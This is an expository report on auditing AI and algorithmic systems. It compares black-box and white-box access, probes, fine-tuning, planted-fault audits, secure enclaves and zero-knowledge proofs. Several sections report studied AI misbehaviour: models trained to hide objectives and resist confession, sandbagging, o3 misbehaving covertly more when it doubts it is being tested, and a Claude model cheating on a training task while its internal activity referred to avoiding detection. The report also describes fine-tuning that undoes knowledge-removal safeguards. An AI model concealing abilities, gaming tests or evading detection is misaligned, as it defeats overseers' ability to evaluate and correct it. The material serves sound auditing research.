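Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. Even a carefully designed system can absorb prejudices, and auditors can only tell whether it has discriminatory effects by examining its actual outcomes. Suppose a city has always investigated one neighbourhood more heavily than the rest. Its records will show more violations there, and a model trained on them will recommend more investigations in the same place. Even if the city proved that it applied the model identically to everyone, the neighbourhood would still bear more than its share of investigations.

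Kroll and colleagues are sceptical of audits that look only at inputs and outputs, because these cover a small fraction of the possible cases and rarely explain why the system treated two people differently. This is a fair reason to combine such audits with other evidence. A proof that an official followed the announced rule protects individuals from being singled out, and a study of results can show that the rule itself puts a whole group at a disadvantage.

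The two sides also disagree about what American law lets an organisation do about bias that an audit has found. Kim thinks that Kroll and colleagues misread the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* if they take it to prevent an organisation from correcting that bias. On Kim's reading, the employer in that case acted against identifiable people because of their race, and an organisation may still revise a program for future decisions.

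### Google's argument for testing inputs and outputs

In 2021, while lobbying the EU over a draft of the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Its example was input/output auditing, which needs only black-box access. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. They compare such testing to judging software without being able to read or change its code. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, and the auditor cannot examine the system's parts separately to find the source of a fault.

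Google had a point about learned models, but "always" is too strong. The journalists learned far more about how Rotterdam's model treated women by running it than they could have from the training code. For DNA mixtures, however, Matthews and colleagues note that experts recognise no single correct likelihood ratio, even when they know whose DNA is in the mixture. A black-box tester of FST could have counted how often it wrongly implicated people, but would have had no obvious reason to suspect that it was discarding loci. The experts who read the code found the function that did this, and later tests measured its effect.

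An audit may also have to check more than performance. In its general recommendations on regulating AI, Google says that audits before release should focus on processes. A system's answers reveal little about these processes.

Industry groups have continued to resist deeper access. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, asked the EU to remove the AI Act's provisions on source code, and in 2026 the software industry group BSA called the access proposed for the EU's evaluators too open-ended. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, supported the proposal's broad powers.

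Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure can be partial. An organisation could publish its error rates and show its code only to regulators. They accept that secrecy can protect trade secrets and stop people from gaming a system, but they want regulators and courts to test these justifications, because an organisation may also use secrecy to hide bad decisions. Confidential access was enough to expose the fault in the FST case, where defence experts found the hidden function while the code was still under a protective order.

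## Examining the model's weights and internal activity

Nobody can read billions of weights the way the defence experts read the code of New York's DNA program, so auditors with white-box access test the model instead. They can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, train a probe to find what information its activations carry, or fine-tune the model to see whether an ability it seems to lack is only suppressed.

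### Searching for failures with gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into a calculation. In the toy credit model with a = 2 and b = −3, another $10,000 of income adds 2 points to the score and another missed payment subtracts 3, so the gradient is (2, −3). In a large model the slopes vary with the input, so a computer has to calculate them each time.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether slight changes to a photograph could make a classifier mistake a stop sign for another sign. The photograph consists of 10,000 numbers, and the classifier reports how confident it is. Without the weights, the auditor can change one number slightly, run the classifier again and measure how much its confidence changes. Measuring the effect of every number this way takes 10,000 runs for the first step of the search alone. With the weights, a computer can calculate all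 10,000 effects together, as a gradient, in about the time a few runs take. The auditor then shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the confidence, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this until the classifier gets the sign wrong or further steps stop helping.

Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box searches are slower ways of doing the same thing. Some estimate the gradient from large numbers of queries. Others find an input that makes a model with public weights fail, then try it on the closed model.

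Gradients are harder to use with text, because there is no word 1% of the way from "loan" to "lender". They can still indicate which replacements are worth trying, which helps because there are so many possibilities. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) than particles in the known universe. Some searches that don't use gradients remain competitive for text, and they find different failures. People looking for failures tend to find prompts in ordinary language, while gradient searches often produce strings that look like gibberish. An auditor concerned about attackers needs to know about both kinds, but ordinary users, such as a bank's customers, are unlikely to type the gibberish strings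 by accident.

Anyone who can run the model can confirm a failure that a search finds. But a search may miss failures because it stopped at an input that no small change would bring closer to failure, even if a larger change would have exposed one. Auditors should therefore start searches from many different inputs.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier used to predict some fact from a model's activations alone. It is often as simple as the toy credit formula, but its inputs are thousands of activations instead of income and missed payments.

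Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a language model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor could write 500 questions and send each one twice, once from a user who mentions being conservative and once from a user who mentions being liberal. One clearly slanted pair of answers would be evidence of pandering, and the auditor could repeat the question to rule out chance. If none of the pairs differed in slant, the model would probably pander on fewer than 0.6% of such questions, because at that rate the auditor would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no case (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). But this holds only for questions like those tested. If the test covered only taxes, the model might still pander on gun laws, or to users who reveal their politics indirectly.

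With white-box access, the auditor could also train a probe:

1. Collect a few thousand conversations, half with conservative users and half with liberal ones.
2. Run the model on each conversation and record its activations just before it starts to answer.
3. Train a small classifier on most of these recordings to tell the two groups apart.
4. Test the classifier on the conversations left out of its training.

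If the probe is right only about half the time, it does no better than guessing. This suggests that the activations at that point carry no information about the user's politics, in which case the model could hardly tailor its answer to them. Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence against pandering than any set of answers that show none, because it does not depend on how the auditor judged each answer.

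The probe would probably succeed, since the user has just stated a political view and a capable model is likely to encode it. But the model could encode every user's politics and still answer them all the same way, so the probe's success would not show that the model panders. To test for pandering, the auditor could shift the activations in the direction that the probe associates with conservatives and see whether the answers change, or simply go back to comparing pairs of answers.

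A probe may also miss information that is present in the activations. Suppose the model represents the user's politics in two activations, which have the same sign for conservatives and opposite signs for liberals. A probe that only computes a weighted sum of activations cannot detect this pattern. The auditor may also have recorded activations from the wrong layer (one of the successive stages of the model's computation) or used too few examples.

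One safeguard is to test the probe on a case with a known answer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested ways to detect "sandbagging", where a model conceals what it can do. Their auditors trained probes to recognise deception, using activations from models instructed to play an honest or a dishonest character. They then told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose. For one model it did not, so they discarded that probe. Later analysis showed they were right to discard it, because its scores were no higher when the model was really sandbagging.

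Probes also gave false alarms. Two of the models had a harmless habit of overusing double negatives, which repeatedly set off the deception probes. The auditors noticed this but had no straightforward way to correct for it.

### Fine-tuning to find suppressed abilities

Two models may both score 25% on a biology test with four options per question, which is what guessing would give. One may never have learned the subject, while the other learned it and then had further training that stopped it from answering correctly. Fine-tuning can help tell them apart. If a model's score jumps after training on far too few examples to teach the subject, most of the knowledge was probably there already.

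Che and colleagues applied eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge to a small public model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model answered 70% of the test questions correctly. The method that best combined removing the knowledge with keeping the model useful lowered the score to 26%. The best of five prompt-based searches raised it only to 28%, so a black-box auditor could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best of six methods that altered the model's activations or weights raised it to 66%. A small amount of further training was enough to undo every removal method that left the model generally useful.

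They also tested whether altering a model helps predict the worst output that prompting could produce. In 64 of 65 versions of the model, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based search. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompting method that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 of the 65 versions. An auditor can therefore treat the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate that prompting will seldom exceed.

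The gain in predictive accuracy was smaller. Che and colleagues predicted the worst result of prompting from the results of four other tests. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 when all four tests used prompts and 0.83 when the four could include tests that altered the model, so the share of variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%. The comparison shows that altering a model adds information to prompting, but not that it predicts better than prompting by itself. All 65 versions also came from the same small model.

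The importance of a high score after fine-tuning depends on who will be able to fine-tune the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune it as the auditor did. If the model is available only through a chat window, the 66% score greatly overstates what an ordinary user could get from it, unless the weights leak.

Fine-tuning can also make an honest model look as if it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues' auditors trained each model on a single worked answer, hoping to reveal hidden ability without teaching anything new. Later analysis confirmed that this restored the performance of both sandbagging models, but it also raised an honest model's score on hard science questions by 10 percentage points. At noughts and crosses, honest models improved to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the example's moves. Auditors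 should therefore give a model known to be honest the same fine-tuning and compare the gains, though this doesn't remove all the false alarms.

### Audits of models with planted faults

To compare kinds of access, researchers often plant a fault in a model so that they know what a successful audit should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which set a pattern for later experiments, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. Four teams of people who did not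 know about the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the same audit many times. At first these agents depended heavily on training data. One of their tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a list of recognisable features. Agents succeeded with it only when the autoencoder's own training data included the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as a way to search those documents rather than to read the model's internals.

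Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the audit with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. In it, one language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. Agents using the tool identified the hidden objective without access to the training data. The tool's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, although its own training text did not include the invented documents.

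Access to the right data worked well too. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with data from every stage did worse because they assumed the fault came from later stages and mostly searched there.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They made 56 versions of the public model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent audited each version 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only use ordinary chat.

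The best results came when a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts and the agent received all the answers together. Three forms of this method succeeded in 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% of audits. When the agent had to write the same kinds of prompt itself, it did no better than with chat, partly because it often did not use them. Some of these prompts made the audited model continue a piece of plain text, and others made it write the user's next message instead of its own. They count as black-box prompts, but many public chat products do not allow them, so an auditor may still have to ask the developer for access.

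The tools that used the model's internals helped with only some versions. On the versions that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions with the more thorough training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool, which shifted the activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often generated false confessions, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

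Sometimes the agent had the evidence but did not understand it. One version of the audited model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable auditor might have made better use of the clue.

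Taylor and colleagues' experiment used human auditors and included honest models that could cause false alarms. A team of three or four people had to decide which of five models were sandbagging. For the first 160 person-hours, they could question the models and use probes but could not fine-tune the models. They then had another 80 person-hours in which fine-tuning was allowed. The table gives the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

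| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of a weaker model | 95% | 95% |

The team judged only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Before fine-tuning, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The probes had correctly indicated that Cedar was deceptive, but the team did not consider them reliable enough. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar and largely cleared Maple. The team also lowered its estimate for Oak, though it had not had time to fine-tune that model on the one task where it was sandbagging.

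Yew shows how much expectations can affect an audit. It was identical to a model the team already knew to be honest, except for extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a bigger model to be more capable, so they treated Yew's ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

These results come from a single team auditing models that its opponents had designed to fool it, so they do not give a general success rate. They do suggest that auditors can use fine-tuning to detect sandbagging they would miss by questioning the model, provided they have time to try it on every relevant task.

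### Faults that nobody planted

A planted fault may be unusually easy to find by reading activations. For instance, a model trained to keep a word secret can represent that word internally even during unrelated conversations, so an auditor only has to look for a concept that does not belong. Many natural faults involve ordinary features of the conversation, so the activations may not look unusual.

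Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether three tools for reading activations help with natural faults. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for the random numbers the code produced. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

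The researchers collected many such cases. For each, they showed an AI agent the conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations). None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two audited models, or for predicting agents from any of the three companies.

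The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. In cases where changing the prompt did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly gave the cause only 0.6% of the time. Black-box access was enough to establish the cause of faults like these, because the researchers could change the prompt and count the results. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations, so their result is not evidence against methods that alter the model, such as fine-tuning.

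Natural language autoencoders are common in audits before release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives two examples. After a model called Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to avoiding detection. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, the tool led researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers.

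The second example shows that the tool can be useful, since the researchers confirmed the suggestion by finding the data. But they may not have needed the tool. When Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI model descriptions of this behaviour and three others that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with the tool, the model could guess the cause of each without seeing any activations.

The descriptions can also be false. For example, the tool may claim that a text names a particular king when the text mentions only a royal dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims often get the general theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims with a short extra stage of training, but found that longer training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks even as it gets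 better at rebuilding activations. An auditor should therefore use the descriptions as leads and check them by other means.

Activations may not contain the answers to some questions. Bazzani and Mossing tried to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. None of their improvements to the tool helped, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

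### Apollo Research's argument for deeper access

Despite such results, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that outside evaluators can no longer rely on black-box tests for risks such as deception, mainly because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them.

Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. A black-box auditor could not have run this experiment. Apollo also cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic used tools for reading activations and found signs that the model recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, although it wrote this down in only 0.8%.

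Apollo wants evaluators to have at least the model's full written reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it. If a developer can alter a model's activations to make it less able to recognize that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It also thinks they should generally get any access that the developer's own testers relied on. Apollo tests models for the leading developers and would benefit from these rules, but equal access is easy to defend, because an outsider can hardly check an internal result without being able to repeat the test.

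The evidence is strongest for requests to change the model or its reasoning. The o3 experiment measured a change in behaviour, and Che and colleagues' fine-tuning recovered knowledge that prompts had missed. The case for requesting activations is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure of test recognition is useful for comparing tests but does not show how often a model really believes it is in one. Activations may still be worth requesting because some questions have no better source. For example, an auditor cannot learn from a prompt experiment alone whether a model silently recognised a test. But the auditor should report how well the tool used to interpret the activations performed on cases with known answers.

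### Why nobody can yet prove that a fault is absent

For the toy credit model with a = 2, an auditor can prove that a higher income never lowers anyone's score, because income appears only once in the formula and its weight is positive. Nobody can yet similarly prove that a large language model never panders or never conceals an ability. Casper and colleagues hope that understanding a model's computations in detail will allow stronger assurances. However, the thorough analyses they cite cover simple tasks, and they call extending such analyses to large models an open challenge.

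Existing tools leave too much unexamined. A probe detects only what the auditor thought to test for, so a probe for political views would not reveal that a model gives special treatment to employees of one company. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders captured between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations they described. Even if every description were true, a fault could lie in the uncaptured variation or in a layer the tool did not cover.

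Taylor and colleagues ran into this problem when they set the rules for their experiment. They needed to be sure that the honest models were not sandbagging, but training sometimes lowered a model's scores. They had no reliable way to verify that such a model had really lost the ability, even though their own colleagues had trained it and had all the weights. They therefore required every honest model to score no more than five percentage points below the model it came from.

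## Giving auditors deep access without leaking the system

A developer that fears a leak will offer auditors less access, which makes the audit weaker. Several arrangements are meant to avoid this by letting auditors run deep tests while limiting what they can take away.

### Who fears a leak, and what has leaked so far

Developers fear that someone will steal the weights or learn enough about the training methods to copy the model. Evaluators worry that a developer will see their test questions and train on them, perhaps by accident, which would make later scores meaningless. Leaks could also harm other people, because criminals could misuse a stolen model with its safeguards removed, and training data may contain personal records.

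There is good evidence that test questions leak. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong signs that about half of the 31 models they examined had been trained on leaked questions. This does not show that audits caused the leaks, since many tests are public. Personal data has leaked during an audit at least once, when Rotterdam's charts turned out to contain welfare recipients' records.

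There is much less evidence that auditors leak models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the work of a taskforce at the think tank RUSI. It gives real examples of each risk but says that these do not necessarily come from evaluations and that some of the threats are hypothetical. In the closest case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. American prosecutors have also charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about its AI data centres. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models by collecting large numbers of their answers, which requires only black-box access.

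Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. That seems plausible. There are few known leaks by auditors, but this is only mildly reassuring because few auditors have had deep access and companies disclose few incidents.

The taskforce rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows some of the ratings.

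| Access | Theft of the model | Copying its design | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |
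| Internal test results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The rating for tampering may be too high for many audits, because an auditor can fine-tune a separate copy that the developer later deletes.

### An interface that runs the auditor's tests

With structured access, the model stays on the developer's servers and the auditor sends instructions through an interface. For example, an auditor could submit 50 training examples, have the servers fine-tune a copy of the model on them, and receive the copy's answers to a test. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any white-box method but cannot copy the weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was an early and much more limited example.

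Test results can reveal a model's weights even if the weights never leave the server. Suppose a lender hides the two weights in the toy credit model but reports the model's scores. An applicant with an income of $10,000 and no missed payments scores 2, so the weight for income must be 2. Another with the same income and one missed payment scores −1, so the weight for missed payments must be −3.

A large model is much harder to reconstruct, but its layers contain many sums of this kind. Someone who could record the output of one of these sums for enough different known inputs could solve for its weights in the same way. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that sharing the products of weights and activations may be riskier than sharing a small subset of the weights.

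An interface can reduce this risk by limiting what it returns, for instance by giving a probe's accuracy but not the activations behind it. The auditor then has less to examine if the result looks odd. Casper and colleagues want a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and somebody adjudicates the objection.

The auditor also depends on the developer's software, which may not support new methods and may let the developer see every test. The auditor needs some way to confirm that the software is running the right model. Casper and colleagues regard designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem.

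### Tests written on a mock model

A mock model is a stand-in that accepts the same inputs as the real one but contains nothing secret. The auditor gets complete access to the mock, uses it to write and debug a test, and then submits the code to run on the real model. The developer should read the code before running it, because a dishonest auditor could write a test that includes the weights in its results.

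A mock model can show that a test runs, but not whether it suits the real model. For example, an auditor looking for the layer that best reveals a user's politics can't find it using a mock with random weights. Such a test may need several rounds on the real model, and someone has to approve each one.

Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the nonprofit OpenMined tried this procedure in 2024, using public material instead of real secrets. The model was GPT-2, and the test data was five rows from a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. At this rate, an auditor who revised a test 20 times would spend about nine hours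 getting approvals.

### Secure rooms at the developer's site

A developer can avoid many of these approvals by inviting auditors to work in a secure room on its premises. The auditors use the developer's computers and can have unrestricted white-box access, so they can follow up a surprising result immediately. Charnock and colleagues list similar precautions that other industries routinely use, including escorts, personnel screening and rooms for reading documents.

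Secure rooms suit work in which auditors use each result to choose the next experiment, such as fine-tuning or tracing a fault through the model's activations. But they are expensive, require auditors to travel, and can't prevent them from remembering a clever design.

The developer may also be able to watch the tests. The European Commission can make a provider turn off logging during its evaluations, but a private auditor would have to negotiate for this. Without logs, the developer would find it harder to trace a leak.

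### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. A developer can put its weights inside and an auditor can add secret test questions, and neither sees what the other has supplied. Trask and colleagues explain the process in *Double Blind Evals*:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it, which the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
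2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip signs a hash, a short string computed from all the software in the enclave. The developer and the auditor each check that it matches the software they agreed to use.
4. Both sides send in their secret material through encrypted connections and approve the code.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

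The hash identifies the software but does not show that it is safe, so both sides still need to review the code. Either side may want to hide part of its own code. The enclave can allow this if the hidden part uses only an approved list of operations that cannot send data out, such as adding two sets of numbers.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of this method on one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the partners as OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the auditing research institute AVERI, and MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI.

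AVERI tested the model with prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve and no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

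The trial went further than the 2024 pilot because both sides had real secrets to protect. But it was still a black-box audit, since the evaluators only sent prompts and read answers. An enclave could also run white-box tests, but the parties would have to restrict the results, because returning raw activations from an enclave could reveal as much about the weights as returning them through an interface.

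AVERI also had to trust Google more than the method ideally requires. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer work together to break it. Here, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and the evaluators relied on its services to sign and verify the report on the enclave's software. Nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, because some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary and replacing it would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The arrangement probably protected the prompts well against an accidental leak, but less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them.

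Trask and colleagues cite an estimate from Nvidia, the maker of the chip, that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed. They think the bottleneck is the human work of reviewing code and making legal agreements. Enclaves would also need to span many chips to hold the largest models, and the timing of messages between chips might reveal details of a model's design.

Researchers have found ways to attack earlier enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes a similar system, concedes that users must still trust the hardware makers. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

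### Zero-knowledge proofs and what they cost

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the computation itself and proves that it did so correctly without revealing the weights. Unlike an enclave, this does not require anyone to trust a chip maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three things that such proofs can certify:

- A particular model produced a given output.
- The developer carried out each training step on the data and weights it had committed to.
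- The training had a certain property, such as adding the promised amount of random noise to protect privacy.

These proofs used to be far too slow to be practical for language models. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that proofs for GPT-2 took 3,600 seconds per token three years earlier and now take 1.5 seconds. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but newer methods also work on much larger models.

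*Sable* (2026) compares how long different systems take per model weight, per token. One system, zkLLM, took 30.2 trillionths of a second on a model with 13 billion weights, or about 0.4 seconds per token. *Sable*'s own method took 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second on a model with about 32 billion weights, or roughly 0.02 seconds per token. Part of the improvement came from a faster chip. *Sable*'s proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they do not guarantee that the weights stay secret.

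A third system, FlashProve, does provide zero knowledge. Its proofs took 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each active parameter (one the model uses for that token). If an auditor wanted proofs for 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, from a model with 100 billion active parameters, each token would take 0.056 seconds at that rate, and the whole job would take about six and a half days on one high-end chip. FlashProve's figure is for texts of about 1,000 tokens, and long conversations would probably take more time per token.

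*Beyond Training* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that the method needs further research before it can be used on the most advanced models and that its costs are orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. This judgement concerns a service that attaches a proof to every output, whereas an auditor might need proofs for only a sample. None of the four vendors that *Beyond Training* examined sold such a product. The start-up Attestable launched in August 2026 with proofs for language models, but according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company's published results were early ones from a single chip and its system could handle only 16,000 tokens at a time.

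The method is already practical for small models. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), generating a proof took less than a second for small models that work on tables of data, and checking one took about a third of a second or less. Many credit-scoring tools use this kind of data.

Proofs about training are slower to prepare. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to commit to the weights, or about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving the parts of the computation the method covers then took about 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens.

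Even a proof that was easy to compute would establish only the statement it was designed for. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes proofs that a model is accurate or fair on a given set of test data. The developer and the auditor normally both know that data, so a developer that receives it early enough could tune the model to pass. An auditor also cannot use a proof to explore a model and find faults that nobody thought to test for.

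### Contracts, accounts and access logs

All of these arrangements still need ordinary security. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access to only the information each evaluator needs, and logs of who opened which files. A contract can also require evaluators to keep information confidential and set rules for how they work.

Hurel and colleagues list further terms that a contract could include. Evaluators could promise to destroy data after the audit, not to collect outputs for training another model, and to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. In return, the developer could promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Both sides share many of the duties. For instance, if an evaluator's account stays active after the audit, the evaluator should have reported it and the developer should have closed it.

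Financial auditing shows how the law can support such contracts. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors in the United States receive training in confidentiality and sign non-disclosure clauses, while a public board sets common standards for registered firms. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts conflicts of interest, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can act against auditors who use inside information for personal gain. A similar law for AI auditors could, for example, bar them from owning shares in a company they audit or from advising its competitors.

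Confidential financial accounts lose much of their value once a company publishes its results, but a stolen model can remain useful for a long time, and nobody can recall the copies. Punishing the auditor afterwards would not undo the damage, so AI audits need stronger technical barriers than financial audits, as well as penalties.

Nuclear inspection is a precedent for auditing on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who regularly enter some of the world's most sensitive facilities. But they work under agreements between states, while most AI auditors have only a contract with the company. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether developers without outside legal support could make auditors follow security rules as reliably as employees do. A model is also much easier to steal than nuclear material, because a thief can copy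 the file and leave the original in place.

### What the RUSI taskforce recommends

The taskforce held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including people from the leading AI companies. Google supported the project. RUSI published the taskforce's recommendations in May 2026. They concern private evaluators of closed models, not government inspectors.

Hurel and colleagues first want everyone to use the same terms for access and to state which kinds of evaluation need which kinds of access. They suggest starting with Charnock and colleagues' levels, AL1 to AL3, but their own RUSI report changes what the levels contain. It moves the model's unedited written reasoning from AL1 to AL2. It also includes the full training data in AL3, where Charnock and colleagues include a detailed breakdown of that data. Two parties could therefore sign a contract for "AL3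 access" and expect different things.

The taskforce also wants shared security practices. Evaluators should ask only for the access they need, and developers should make it technically difficult to extract anything more. Both should agree in advance on how to respond to a leak or a dangerous discovery. Hurel and colleagues want AI evaluators to work more closely with cybersecurity specialists, who have decades of experience with problems such as stolen passwords and forgotten accounts.

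Finally, they recommend that developers and evaluators collect data on incidents and on how well the safeguards work, share what they learn, and use it to revise the risk ratings. This may be the most useful recommendation, because developers have little evidence for deciding whether a request is too risky. Hurel and colleagues suggest a trial limited to security incidents involving access, which companies might accept more readily than a general duty to report everything that goes wrong.

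## Deciding how much weight to give measured outcomes

Outcome testing judges a system by its outputs and their real-world results over many cases. An auditor who can measure how a system treats people may not need to know much about how it works. The traditional alternative in discrimination law is input scrutiny, which judges a system by what information about people it may use.

Much of the debate over how much weight to give measured outcomes concerns lending. For nearly 50 years, American lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate, and they have used algorithms for most of that time. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls lenders' compliance programmes probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice.

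### The argument in four premises

The legal scholar Talia Gillis, in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), argues that regulators should judge credit algorithms by their results. The argument has four premises:

1. A system affects people through what it does, such as the interest rate it sets.
2. A learned rule is usually too complex for anyone to tell, by reading it, how it will treat a group.
3. Removing forbidden information from the inputs may achieve little, because a model can rebuild it from the information that remains.
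4. An auditor can run an automated rule on a fixed set of cases before it affects anyone, which is impossible with human decision-makers.

If these claims are true, an auditor who wants to know whether a system disadvantages a group should measure the system's results and give little weight to its list of inputs.

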